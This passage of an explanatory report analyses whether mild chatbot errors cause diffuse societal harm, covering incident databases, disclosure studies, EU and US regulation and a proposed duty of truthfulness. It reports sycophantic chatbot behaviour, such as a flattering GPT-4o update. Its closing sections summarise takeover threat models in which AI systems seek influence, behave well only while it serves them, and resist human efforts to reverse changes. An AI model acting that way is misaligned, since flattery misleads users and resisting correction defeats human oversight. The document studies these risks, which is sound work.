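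Now suppose the developer has to pay $40 million into a fund and cannot take back any leftover money. The lawyers still get $10 million and the users $4 million, and the court gives the remaining $26 million to charity. The users are no better off than before, and critics could reasonably ask why the lawyers received more than twice as much as their clients. But if sparing half of the users from the error would have halved the fund, the fix would have saved the developer $20 million and been worth making.

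## Reporting schemes, regulators and a proposed duty of truthfulness

Even a class action needs members who have suffered a loss that a court recognises, but some other remedies do not. Researchers can collect reports of AI errors and look for patterns, regulators can act before anyone complains, and lawmakers could make developers responsible for how truthful their models are in general.

### Why incident databases miss slow harm

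Airlines and hospitals learn from records of accidents and near misses, and several organisations now keep similar records for AI. The editors of the AI Incident Database work mainly from news reports and other public documents. They define an incident as an alleged "harm or near harm event" involving an AI system. A self-driving car that runs a red light clearly meets this definition, but Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, describe cases that are harder to match to it.

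Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Dutch officials wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and many children went into foster care. It is unclear when the harm started, or whether to record one incident or one for each family. A popular chatbot can also make the same mistake with thousands of people, so the editors proposed recording repeats as "variants" of a known incident.

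The editors find entries especially difficult to analyse or compare with others when the harm may be invisible in any one person's experience. They do record some of these harms, such as a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the result.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 incidents from this database and a similar one called AIAAIC. Both databases define an incident as a single event, and AIAAIC adds that it must be sudden, so harms that build up over months or years are unlikely to appear. Malicious use, such as deepfake scams, contributed to 198 incidents, while false statements by a model contributed to only 56. Several of those 56 involved invented material presented in court, where an opponent has a reason to check it.

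These counts don't show that deepfakes are more common than wrong answers, because, as Li and colleagues warn, sensational problems probably get more reports. Hardly any of Google's wrong search summaries would interest a journalist. The editors could create one entry for each recurring fault, such as the false answer about travel insurance, but somebody would still have to find the fault first.

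### What companies tell investors

Companies listed on American stock markets must tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these warnings cover the harms that AI systems cause. They found 1,901 incidents where a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. They sorted the incidents and the companies' warnings into the same 24 types of risk, then checked whether each company had disclosed the type of risk that led to the incident.

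The companies had done so for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to social systems, which include disinformation and concentrations of power. For damage to the public's shared information, the count was zero out of 65. False or misleading output counts as a system failure in this scheme, so many companies do warn in their filings that a chatbot may be inaccurate, but they don't describe what the inaccuracy might do to public knowledge.

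Allmendinger and colleagues tested whether chance could explain this pattern by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents within each year. If it did, companies would have warned in advance of about 29% of the social harms, but they actually warned of 1%.

The study suggests that companies disclose a harm when somebody can make them pay for it. A person who suffers discrimination or loses their privacy may complain or sue, and companies disclosed those risks more often than social harms, though for fewer than half of the incidents. Disinformation affects the public as a whole, so one person rarely has a claim. This fits the argument about diffuse harm, but the researchers could see only what companies disclosed, not what each harm was likely to cost them. The study also leaves out private companies such as OpenAI and relies on databases that miss slow harm.

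Securities filings are written for investors, so they contain little about harm to the public. Allmendinger and colleagues favour making companies disclose harm to others as well, or having public authorities impose fines that would make the harm matter to investors. They cite evidence that injuries in American mines fell after operators had to include safety records in their filings. Unlike mine operators, who can count injuries, chatbot developers would have to report losses that nobody has measured. A general warning may not change much either. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents led a company to revise its warning in a way that named the technology, product or harm involved.

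### Pooling users' reports

Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, propose a way to learn from experiences too minor to make the news. Each scheme would cover one AI system and work in three steps:

1. People who use the system, or are affected by it, report specific experiences. For a chatbot, a report might contain the conversation and a short note about what went wrong.
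2. An administrator pools the reports over time and looks for patterns. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body.
3. When a pattern meets a chosen condition, the administrator acts. A developer might restore an earlier model, a hospital might restrict how staff use the tool, and a campaign group might gather evidence for a lawsuit.

Their model is the American reporting system for vaccine side effects. One patient's heart inflammation after a vaccination proves very little, so officials look for side effects that appear more often than expected. Doctors were the first to notice heart inflammation after Covid-19 vaccinations, but analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the added risk was mainly in younger men.

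The condition for acting has to allow for some groups reporting problems more readily than others. Suppose 10% of a bank's loan applicants belong to one group, which sends in 20% of the complaints about its lending software. If its members were 1.5 times as likely as others to report the same problem, they would send in about 14% of complaints even if the software treated everyone equally. The administrator has to decide how large a difference in reporting is plausible, and act only when the group's share of complaints is too large for that difference and chance to explain.

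Repeated checks also raise the risk of false alarms. If the administrator tests each week's reports separately and accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm over 20 weeks is 64%. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend methods designed for data that keeps arriving.

Complaints may achieve less if they are handled one by one than if they are pooled. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned and requires a response. Academics have found wider problems by analysing the complaints together, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or new law that came from the database as a whole.

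Pooled complaints may help explain why OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update so quickly. Likes and reposts on Twitter crudely pooled complaints about the flattery, which was easy to reproduce and often funny. At about the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose conversations with ChatGPT seemed to feed spiritual delusions. OpenAI responded less decisively in public to those posts, perhaps partly because they read as separate personal stories, though the problem was also harder to fix.

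A formal scheme could fail if people organise false reports or don't bother to report at all. A developer that runs its own scheme can ignore or hide the results, and an outside group can run out of money. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, collected reports from YouTube users about videos they regretted watching, and found that YouTube had recommended a disproportionate share of them. YouTube replied publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed anything in response.

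### Finding errors that nobody notices

A reporting button makes complaining easier, but it doesn't help anyone notice an error. The table compares two hypothetical errors by a chatbot that gives a billion answers a month, assuming that 2% of people who notice an error report it.

| | Absurd error | Plausible error |
|---|---|---|
| People who receive it | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share who notice | 50% | 0.01% |
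| People who notice | 5,000 | 100 |
| Reports | 100 | 2 |
| Expected number in a random sample of 10,000 answers | 0.1 | 10 |

The plausible error reaches a hundred times as many people but produces one-fiftieth as many reports. An administrator who relied on reports would investigate the absurd error and probably never hear of the plausible one. Reports and random checks work best together, because if testers drew 10,000 answers at random and had experts check them, they would expect to find ten examples of the plausible error but would probably miss the absurd one.

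The cost of sampling depends on how rare the error is. If it appears in a share p of all answers, a random sample of n answers includes at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. For an error in one answer per thousand, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of including one. At $10 per expert check, that costs $30,000. For an error in one answer per million, the same chance requires three million answers and $30 million. Testers can reduce the cost by sampling within a topic, because an error about flight compensation may be very rare among all answers but common among answers to delayed passengers.

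To draw such a sample, testers need to know what people ask. Anthropic has a system called Clio that groups conversations with Claude into topics, and testers could use the results to choose their questions. Outside groups usually can't see real conversations, so they have to write their own questions, as Which? did. Giving them access would raise a privacy problem, because people tell chatbots about their health, debts and marriages.

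Even with more money, sampling can also miss a slant between groups if testers check answers one at a time. They need paired tests to detect it.

### What European regulators can act on

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. An incident is serious if it leads directly or indirectly to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The Act's high-risk duties do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Allmendinger and colleagues point out that even then the reports will go to the authorities and not to the public.

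A needless insurance premium is not on the list of reportable incidents, however many people pay it. Bias in care assessments might count as a breach of rights if the software is classed as high-risk and the bias breaks equality law. But a provider has to report an incident only once it has established a link to its system, or a reasonable likelihood of one, so it has nothing to report unless someone tests for the bias.

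The Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risk". The legal definition, as set out in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024), covers foreseeable negative effects on public health, fundamental rights or society as a whole that can spread at scale. The Act's introductory text mentions false content as one example. Uuk and colleagues reviewed 86 academic works and concluded that such risks tend to build up gradually, though they did not judge how plausible each risk was.

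This definition suits diffuse harm much better than the list of serious incidents does. But the risk must also be specific to a model's "high-impact capabilities". A developer could argue that ordinary inaccuracy doesn't qualify, because weaker models also give wrong answers, often more of them. A regulator could reply that, according to the introductory text, the risk grows with a model's reach. The code of practice that accompanies the Act requires developers who sign it to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Ordinary inaccuracy is not among them, though developers must consider other risks as well.

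The Digital Services Act may be more useful. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has designated them, to assess the systemic risks of their services every year, reduce those risks, and pay for independent audits. The risks include negative effects on elections, public health and fundamental rights, and the Act counts a high level of consumer protection among those rights. A pattern of wrong answers about refunds could therefore count as a systemic risk without anyone proving a personal loss.

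Google Search has these duties, and they extend to AI Overviews. A chatbot has them only if the Commission decides it is one of the regulated types of service and designates it. The Act also lets approved researchers request data to study systemic risks, so they could in principle ask Google for a random sample of AI Overviews. Google might object that the data would reveal users' searches or its own trade secrets.

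The Commission has asked companies about false AI answers, but its penalties have mostly been for other problems. In March 2024 it asked Google, Microsoft and other companies how they were dealing with the risks of generative AI, including false information. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading account verification, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers.

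In *Collective Societal Risks*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) argues that EU rules apply mainly when something is illegal or clearly harms an individual. The gradual effects of lawful systems fall outside that model. The board wants better data access, better risk assessment tools and stronger supervision under existing laws rather than new legislation. That approach seems right for search summaries, which the Digital Services Act already covers, but it would help less with a chatbot that the Commission has not designated under the act.

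### Monitoring without a victim

In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Smuha (2021) distinguishes harm to one person, harm to a group, and harm to an interest that everyone shares. A biased facial recognition system that misidentifies a Black shopper harms her, and if it does the same to many others, it harms them as a group. It also harms society, because everyone has an interest in equal treatment, including people the system never scans.

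Smuha gives three reasons why individual lawsuits may not address this wider harm. People often don't know that a system has harmed them. Even if they know, the harm may be too small to justify the cost of a challenge, which is the same problem as the complaint threshold. Or they may accept a harmful practice because they gain from it, like the man in the earlier quarrel who enjoyed hearing that he had nothing to apologise for.

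She looks to environmental law for solutions, because pollution also does much of its damage gradually. Thomas and Bartolo (2022), in *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual*, describe a factory that releases waste into the air once a week. Its neighbours may not know about the releases, and someone who develops asthma may be unable to prove the cause. European law requires developers of major projects to assess the effects in advance and let the public comment. A European agency also publishes independent data on the environment, and members of the public can challenge some official decisions without showing personal harm.

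Smuha would adapt all three measures to AI. The monitoring agency is the most promising for mild errors because it directly addresses the lack of knowledge. Suppose an agency put 500 everyday questions to ten chatbots once a month and spent five minutes checking each of the 5,000 answers. This would take about 417 hours a month, which is the work of roughly three full-time staff. The agency would find only the errors its questions revealed, but it would produce a continuous public record, which no single newspaper test provides.

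The right to challenge official decisions would help less. It could help if a council bought slanted software, but not if a private company's chatbot gave bad advice, because there would be no official decision to challenge. Lu (2025), in *Regulating Algorithmic Harms*, argues that American, European and Japanese rules overlook some algorithmic harms or their cumulative effects. Her remedies include impact assessments and new rights for individuals, but she accepts that these depend on companies disclosing more about their systems, because otherwise few people would know when to use their rights.

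Smuha's comparison with pollution is weakest on measurement. An inspector can measure a chemical in a river and compare it with a legal limit. Smuha accepts that harm to democracy or the rule of law is much harder to measure, although she thinks an agency could break these interests down into more concrete parts. A chatbot's error rate is easier to measure than either kind of harm, but like the amount of waste a factory releases, it doesn't directly show how much harm results.

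### How the FTC polices accuracy claims

In the United States, the FTC's unfairness standard allows it to add up small losses, but in two recent AI cases it acted against advertising claims. DoNotPay sold what it called a robot lawyer and, according to the FTC, never tested whether the product's answers were as good as a human lawyer's. The company agreed to pay $193,000. Workado advertised a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate, but the FTC said independent tests had found it 53% accurate on general text. In 2025 Workado agreed not to make accuracy claims without evidence.

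These cases give a company good reason to test its product before making strong claims about it. They are less useful against a company that makes no specific promise and warns users that its chatbot can make mistakes, as the main developers do. The FTC opened an investigation of OpenAI in 2023, but an investigation doesn't by itself set how accurate a chatbot has to be.

### What counts as careless speech

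Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, propose a duty of truthfulness that would apply even if a developer promised nothing. They worry less about absurd inventions than about what they call careless speech, meaning subtle inaccuracies, oversimplifications and biased answers given in a confident tone. These can mislead experts as well as ordinary users.

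Their definition has two parts. The model must be answering a question that calls for facts, in a way that an average user could reasonably take as true. The answer must also have at least one of these faults:

- It contains false or invented statements
- It relies mainly on one viewpoint when the subject has several established ones
- It is correct but leaves out important context
- It gives no sign of uncertainty where there should be some
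- It cites no sources for its factual claims
- It cites sources that do not exist or that it is not based on
- It summarises a source inaccurately

Most of the mild errors in the earlier cases fit. The travel insurance answer was false, the summary of the diabetes trial left out its conditions, and many chatbots sound more certain than they should. A summary that plays down a woman's care needs could count as incomplete. Telling a man that he owes his sister no apology is harder to classify, because it is more a judgement than a statement of fact.

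Wachter and colleagues separate the immediate harm of being misinformed from a slower harm to shared knowledge. They set aside individuals' financial and reputational losses, which they think existing law already addresses. That is optimistic for losses too small to claim. The slower harm has no single victim, so they propose a duty of truthfulness that developers would owe whether or not a particular victim can be identified.

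The definition of careless speech is very broad. It could cover a chatbot's answer that correctly gives the year of President Kennedy's assassination but cites no source. It could also cover many of Google's search summaries. By Oumi's strict standard, more than 60% of the later answers in its 158-question comparison would have at least one of the faults listed in the definition, mostly because their sources did not fully support them. A regulator would need to separate the faults that mislead people from those that only make an answer harder to check.

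### The autocomplete ruling and the proposed duty

Wachter and colleagues searched EU law for an existing duty to tell the truth. They found only a few such duties, which are mostly vague and apply only to certain sectors, professions or state institutions. Private companies rarely have one. The researchers also examined product and platform laws, including a proposed directive on AI liability that the Commission has since withdrawn.

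The most promising route Wachter and colleagues found starts from a German ruling about Google's autocomplete. A businessman had found that when he typed his name, Google suggested the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". Google argued that its software only reflected what other people had searched for. In 2013, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the suggestions were Google's own content and could violate the man's rights. The researchers think autocomplete strongly resembles language models, which also produce new text from patterns in what other people have written.

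But under the ruling, Google became responsible only after someone told it about a violation, and it did not have to check suggestions in advance. The businessman could report the violation because he had seen his name beside the word "fraud". Nobody would have warned the developers about the slanted answers on flight compensation until Which? tested them. The ruling therefore helps to show that a company can be responsible for text its software composes, but it doesn't require the company to look for errors.

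The proposed duty would fill that gap by requiring companies that provide general-purpose models, or commercial products built on them, to minimise careless speech. They would have to align their models with reliable knowledge and design them to draw on a range of representative sources. Wachter and colleagues want open, democratic processes to guide this work, so that developers do not decide privately what counts as true.

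The duty is only to minimise careless speech. Wachter and colleagues argue that a system trained to predict text will always produce some, because it learns what people often write, whether or not anyone has checked it. They wrote before most chatbots routinely searched the web and linked to sources. That change makes missing references easier to fix, but in the European Broadcasting Union's test the references were still often unreliable.

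### Free speech, disputed facts and cost

American courts would probably strike down a general duty to be accurate. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court overturned a law against lying about military medals and held that false statements don't lose First Amendment protection just because they are false. *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) involved something closer to a chatbot's advice. Two people relied on a published guide to wild mushrooms and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, partly because such a duty could discourage people from publishing ideas.

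Courts have not settled whether a chatbot's answers deserve the same protection. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida, in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, declined at an early stage to treat a chatbot's output as speech. Unlike the mushroom publisher, a developer can correct an error for every future reader at once. A law that made developers test their models and publish the results would restrict less speech than one that punished wrong answers. It might still face a challenge, because in 2024 an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that forced social media companies to report on how they moderated content.

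European law allows more restrictions on speech, but they must be necessary and clear enough for people to know what they forbid. Wachter and colleagues accept that reasonable observers can disagree about whether a particular answer is careless speech, so a fine for a single answer would be difficult to justify. A duty to test regularly and correct known faults would be clearer, because a regulator could check whether the company had done so.

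Someone would still have to decide which answers count as faults. Thomas and Bartolo note widespread unease about leaving the definition of disinformation to governments, who could use that power to silence opponents. They reply that leaving the decision to a few American technology companies is not neutral either. Those companies already decide how their chatbots describe an election or a war. The requirement to represent several viewpoints does not settle the dispute, since someone must still decide which viewpoints are established enough to include.

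Lawmakers could avoid much of this by limiting the duty to questions with an official or easily checked answer. It would then cover visa rules, savings limits and voting deadlines, but not one-sided accounts of a tax proposal. A duty this narrow would not address the slow damage to public debate that worries Wachter and colleagues most, but it would be much harder for a government to abuse.

The cost depends on how developers respond. Checking every answer by hand would be too expensive, since a billion answers a month at $10 each would cost $10 billion. Checking a random 30,000 would cost $300,000, which a large developer could easily afford but a small one might not. A cautious developer might also have its AI answer fewer questions, and that loss could be greater than the expense of checking.

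Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers. 950 are right and worth $2 each, and 50 are wrong and cost $10 each, so users gain $1,400 overall. To comply with the duty, the developer stops answering the 400 questions it is least sure about, which removes 40 wrong answers and 360 right ones. The error rate falls from 5% to 1.7%, but users' overall gain falls to $1,080. If each wrong answer costs $50 instead, as it might with a tax deadline, the same policy turns a loss of $600 into a gain of $680. A sensible duty would therefore allow more errors about museum dates than about medicines, and a regulator would have to judge both how often a chatbot is wrong and how much each kind of mistake is likely to cost.

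## Whether small errors add up to large damage

Finding and correcting mild errors costs money, which is worth spending only if the errors do enough damage in total. There is a good argument that the errors left over from approval training don't do that much damage.

Raters catch most bad mistakes, so the errors that remain after training are usually small. Most are also random. One answer overstates what an airline owes and another understates it, so over millions of users the mistakes roughly cancel out. Users learn which questions a chatbot handles badly and check those answers elsewhere. If an error does become common, somebody notices, and the developer, unlike the publisher of a misprinted reference book, can correct it for everyone at once.

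Earlier technology gives this argument some support. In the 1950s the mathematician George Dantzig had a computer plan his diet, and the first plan included 500 gallons of vinegar. He took vinegar off the list of foods, and the next plan called for 200 bouillon cubes a day. After a few more attempts he gave up. These errors did no harm because nobody could have followed the plans, but he might have followed a plan with slightly too much salt for years.

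The errors are more often small in their wording than in their consequences. Gemini gave a deadline for postal ballots in Pennsylvania that was wrong by only a week, but a voter who relied on it could lose her vote. The claim that the errors are random holds for one kind of total but not for another.

### Which errors cancel

Suppose a million people ask a chatbot to rate a proposed tax reform from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). Each rating contains a shared slant, which adds 0.02 for every user, and a random error, which averages zero and has a standard deviation of 0.3. The random error is typically many times larger than the slant, so nobody could detect the slant from a single answer.

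Averaging a million ratings shrinks the standard deviation of the random error to 0.3 divided by the square root of a million, or 0.0003, while the slant stays at 0.02. If all these people were otherwise undecided and voted according to the rating they received, about 52.7% would vote for the reform instead of 50%. But people also have opinions of their own. If those vary with a standard deviation of 0.4, the vote in favour falls to about 51.6%, which would decide only a close referendum.

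Now suppose the same people ask how much money to set aside for a tax bill, and the errors are the same size in thousands of dollars. Everyone hears a figure that is $20 too high, plus or minus a random error of about $300. Small misses cost little and large ones bring penalties, so let the loss grow with the square of the error, reaching $100 for a miss of $1,000. The average loss per person is then:

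$100 × (0.02² + 0.3²) = $100 × (0.0004 + 0.09) = $9.04

| | Shared slant | Random error |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the average of a million answers | 0.02 | About 0.0003 |
| Total private loss | $40,000 | $9 million |

Random error causes more than 99% of the private loss, because someone who sets aside too little gets no help from a stranger who sets aside too much. The result is similar if the loss is proportional to the size of the error instead of its square, in which case the slant adds about 0.2% to the loss.

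So random errors cancel out in a vote or a consensus, but the losses they cause people do not. Halving the random error would save users $6.75 million on their tax bills. In the referendum it would do harm, because less random error would offset the slant, and the favored side's share of the undecided vote would rise from 52.7% to 55.3%.

The slant outweighs the random error once a group has more than (0.3 ÷ 0.02)², or 225, people, so it would hardly affect a committee of twelve but would noticeably affect a town. The same arithmetic applies to one person whose decisions add up over time. Someone who asks an AI every week how much to save, and gets errors like these, reaches 225 decisions in a little over four years.

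All this assumes that one user's random error is independent of the next user's. People who use the same model also share its temporary faults, such as an out-of-date figure that it repeats for a month. If ρ is the share of the random variation that all N users have in common, the standard deviation of their average error is:

0.3 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ N)

With a million users and a ρ of 1%, this comes to 0.03, which is larger than the slant. Adding more users does not reduce it. The average would be too high one month and too low another, so a model can mislead a whole electorate on a particular day even if it has no lasting slant.

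### Many users with one model

The best measurement of how often an error repeats comes from programming. *The Invisible Ripple Effect* (Haber, 2026) cites a test of 576,000 samples of AI-written code, in which up to 21.7% of the software packages the models recommended did not exist. When the testers repeated their queries, 43% of the invented names consistently came back. An attacker can exploit this by publishing harmful code under a name that models tend to invent. In another case Haber cites, programmers downloaded one such package thousands of times before anyone detected the problem.

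At least in that test, then, invented package names were far from independent random errors. Errors in everyday advice may be more independent, though all six tools that Which? tested showed the slant on flight compensation. Haber, a law professor at the University of Haifa, adds that repetition can look like confirmation. If lawyers at several firms receive the same invented precedent, each may take the others' use of it as a sign that it is real.

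Repetition can also make an error easier to correct. The American newspaper company Gannett used an AI service to write reports of school sports, and fifteen of its papers printed stories with template errors and leftover placeholder text. After readers mocked the stories, Gannett suspended the service, and that one decision stopped the errors everywhere. But Gannett acted because the mistakes were ridiculous. Less obvious errors, such as reports that were wrong about which team deserved to win, could have continued for years without attracting mockery.

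### False output reused as a source

An error can also spread when somebody copies it into a document that others trust. Haber's main example is the invented legal citation. By 1 March 2026, a public database listed 979 court cases worldwide in which someone had detected fabricated citations. In American federal courts, the number of filings with such citations rose from three in 2023 to 56 by early July 2025. Haber searched federal decisions from 1980 to 2022 and found no lawyer penalised for citing a case that did not exist.

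These figures show that fabricated citations have become common in court, but they are little evidence of whether the citations go uncorrected. Opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every case cited against them, so a false source is less likely to survive in court than in most places. Corrections have followed outside court too. In May 2025 a White House health commission published a report with fabricated sources, probably from an AI tool. Officials first dismissed these as formatting issues, then revised the report. The journal *PLOS ONE* retracted an article after finding 18 references it could not verify.

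Whether reuse makes an error grow depends on R, the average number of further documents that copy a false statement from each document containing it. If R is below 1, one original error eventually appears in 1 ÷ (1 − R) documents. If R is above 1, the error keeps spreading until someone intervenes or it runs out of new readers. Suppose ten later writers come across each false citation:

| Share who copy it without checking | R | Documents with the error in the end |
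|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5 | 2 |
| 9% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 12% | 1.2 | Keeps growing |

A modest drop in checking can therefore turn a local error into a lasting one. But nobody seems to have measured R for AI errors. Haber offers no formal method for detecting the spread, which he thinks becomes visible only in retrospect. He also warns that a lack of known permanent errors does not prove there are none. He is right, but this would also be true if corrections worked well, so it is not evidence for his theory.

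Software again offers firmer evidence for part of the process. In one study that Haber cites, nearly 30% of 733 pieces of code written by GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, had security weaknesses. Kolt cites research showing that code models are more likely to write faulty code when the code they start from contains faults. These findings suggest a loop in which weak code leads to more weak code, either directly or through the data used to train later models. Neither finding shows how much weak code the loop adds, and programmers can break the loop with tests and security reviews.

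### Whether users learn to check

The argument that errors are correctable also relies on users becoming more careful. Two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants tested whether warnings help (*Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking*). A misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning, whether the researchers attributed it to a person or to an AI. Warning people about AI beforehand lowered their general trust in AI-generated information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the specific claims afterwards did reduce it, but only the two together removed it entirely.

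General distrust therefore seems to do little to protect people from a particular error. A specific correction works better, but somebody has to know that the claim is false. Months of using a chatbot might teach people more than a warning does, but the experiments did not test this, and people can learn only from the mistakes they discover.

Haber thinks checking is more likely to get worse because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. He cites research on airline pilots, who sometimes missed problems their automated systems had not flagged or followed wrong advice from those systems. Pilots who felt personally accountable made fewer of these errors. That is some reason to expect lawyers to check more carefully once courts begin to penalise them, but a person planning a holiday isn't accountable to anyone. The pilot research also compares people at a single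 point in time, so it doesn't show that chatbot users check less as the years pass.

If users check a chatbot's answers less often as it improves, the share of answers in which they accept an error could rise or fall, depending on how fast it improves. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 10% of the time, and users check half of its answers and catch every error in that half. They accept errors in 5% of answers. If the error rate falls to 6% but users check only 10% of answers, they accept errors in 5.4%, slightly more than before. If the error rate falls to 2%, they accept errors in only 2% of answers even if they stop checking.

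### How long an error lasts

Developers fix errors they find. OpenAI withdrew its flattering update within days, and Google's summaries became more accurate between the two rounds of Oumi's test. The number of errors in circulation also depends on how long each one goes uncorrected.

Suppose a chatbot develops 1,000 new recurring errors every month. Of these, 900 are absurd, and the developer removes them after a month. The other 100 are plausible and last two years, until a new model happens to answer differently. At any one time, the chatbot then has about 900 absurd errors and 2,400 plausible ones. The developer can truthfully say that it fixes nine out of ten errors within a month, even though nearly three-quarters of the errors users could encounter are plausible.

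The numbers are invented, but any correction system that relies on people noticing errors will let plausible ones build up in this way. Replacing a model often helps because it removes old errors that nobody has found. It helps less with a slant that comes from the training method, because the next model may have the same slant, especially if user feedback rewards it.

The errors from approval training are therefore only partly local and correctable. Even random errors can cause substantial private losses, and errors that lean slightly in the same direction can shift a collective judgement. No measurements so far show that these errors grow without limit.

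### How the path to catastrophe is supposed to work

Some researchers expect much worse. They argue that AI could do irreversible damage to society gradually, without a hostile machine suddenly seizing control.

Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, argues that trial and error works best for goals that are easy to measure over short periods, and that machine learning is a very powerful form of it. Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems do what people intend, contrasts persuading someone with helping them find out what is true, and reducing someone's feeling of uncertainty with increasing their knowledge. Both contrasts apply to approval training, because a developer can count good ratings far more easily than it can measure understanding.

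He expects the gap to widen as AI takes over more of the economy and government. A police force that uses AI to reduce complaints, for example, might end up hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the systems would become too complex for human reasoning to correct, and they would work against large-scale attempts to change them. People might still be getting richer, so they might never all agree that something had gone wrong.

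In the second part of the essay, some AI systems learn to seek influence for its own sake and behave well while that serves them. A war or a cyberattack then sets off failures in many automated systems at once, and people cannot regain control. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said the changes would be hard to undo because AI systems would by then be doing almost everything in the world, and almost none of them would want people to reverse the changes.

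Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, comes closer to a theory of accumulated harm. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, caused by one superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a further shock. In the accumulative case, disruptions begin in separate places, spread through connected institutions and amplify one another, and each one leaves society less able to correct the next.

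Kasirzadeh's example is set in 2040. Manipulation, insecure devices, mass surveillance and unemployment have already weakened most countries when an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power on three continents. Markets crash, people no longer trust official information, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Wrong answers from chatbots would be a minor cause at most. The information problems in the scenario come mainly from deepfakes and targeted propaganda, and Kasirzadeh limits her hypothesis to social risks that are "critically significant".

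Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they need people. Governments need taxpayers, and companies need workers and customers. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of the economy. If AI replaced most human work, a government funded by taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens.

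In the milder version of the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but lose their influence over what the economy produces. In the extreme version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs. Kulveit and colleagues stress that making each AI system do what its designer intends would not be enough to prevent this. Their argument hardly depends on errors, since a chatbot that never made a mistake could displace workers even faster.

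### What the catastrophe arguments add to small errors

The argument that mildly wrong answers could lead to a permanent loss of control depends on several further premises. The table compares them with the evidence on mild errors.

| Further premise | Who relies on it | Evidence from mild errors |
|---|---|---|
| AI takes over work and decisions, not just questions | Christiano; Kulveit and colleagues | In most of the cases, a person still decided what to do |
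| Better systems pursue a faulty goal harder | Christiano; Kulveit and colleagues | User ratings made one update much more flattering, but OpenAI withdrew it |
| Damage in one area weakens others | Kasirzadeh; Kulveit and colleagues | No study followed an error this far |
| Correction gets weaker as damage grows | Kasirzadeh; Christiano | Correction is often slow, but nobody has shown that it is getting slower |
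| Competition defeats those who hold back | Christiano; Kulveit and colleagues | Competition may reward mild flattery, but it also discourages extreme flattery |
| Society cannot recover | All three | Some people suffer permanent losses, such as a missed vote, but institutions have recovered |

If each of the six premises has a 50% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all six are true is about 1.6%. If each has an 80% chance, it is about 26%. Nobody has evidence good enough to choose between those figures. Multiplying the chances can also mislead, because not every account depends on all six premises and catastrophe may happen in ways the list leaves out.

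Kasirzadeh accepts that researchers still need dynamic models of how the harms interact, and historical data to test those models. Uuk and colleagues found "irreversible change" among the 13 kinds of systemic risk in their review, but the review counts what academics have written, which is no substitute for such models and data, and Kasirzadeh co-wrote it.

### What the sceptics say

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that fears about AI and misinformation are overblown. False stories were already cheap to produce, and most people see few of them. The small group that consumes most of them does so because it distrusts institutions or holds strong partisan views, not because reliable information is hard to find. Even if AI increases the supply of false stories, people will have no more time to read them. AI can also improve reliable news. The paper cites an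 estimate that misinformation would gain the advantage only if AI increased its appeal 20 to 100 times as much as it increased the appeal of reliable content.

Simon and Altay apply the same reasoning to election campaigns in *Generative AI and elections*. The argument is strongest against the fear that propagandists will flood the internet. It is less reassuring about mild errors, because someone who asks about a savings limit wants the truth and gets the error from a mainstream product. Simon, Altay and Mercier did not examine unintended errors in detail, partly because such errors change with each new version of the tools. They thought some users would be misled but saw no clear way for these errors to spread and create a significant risk for society. Haber has since described a possible way, through professional documents, but has not shown that the errors last.

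Some of their evidence is also dated. They wrote that language models held no direct information about their users, but chatbots can now draw on memories of earlier conversations. They acknowledge that they relied mainly on research from wealthy democracies with strong news media.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, challenge the catastrophe arguments more directly. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because companies must first build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical reply, they also expect people to stay in control and to spend a growing share of their working time supervising AI. If they are right, the first premise in the table is false, or at least will come true slowly enough for institutions to adjust.

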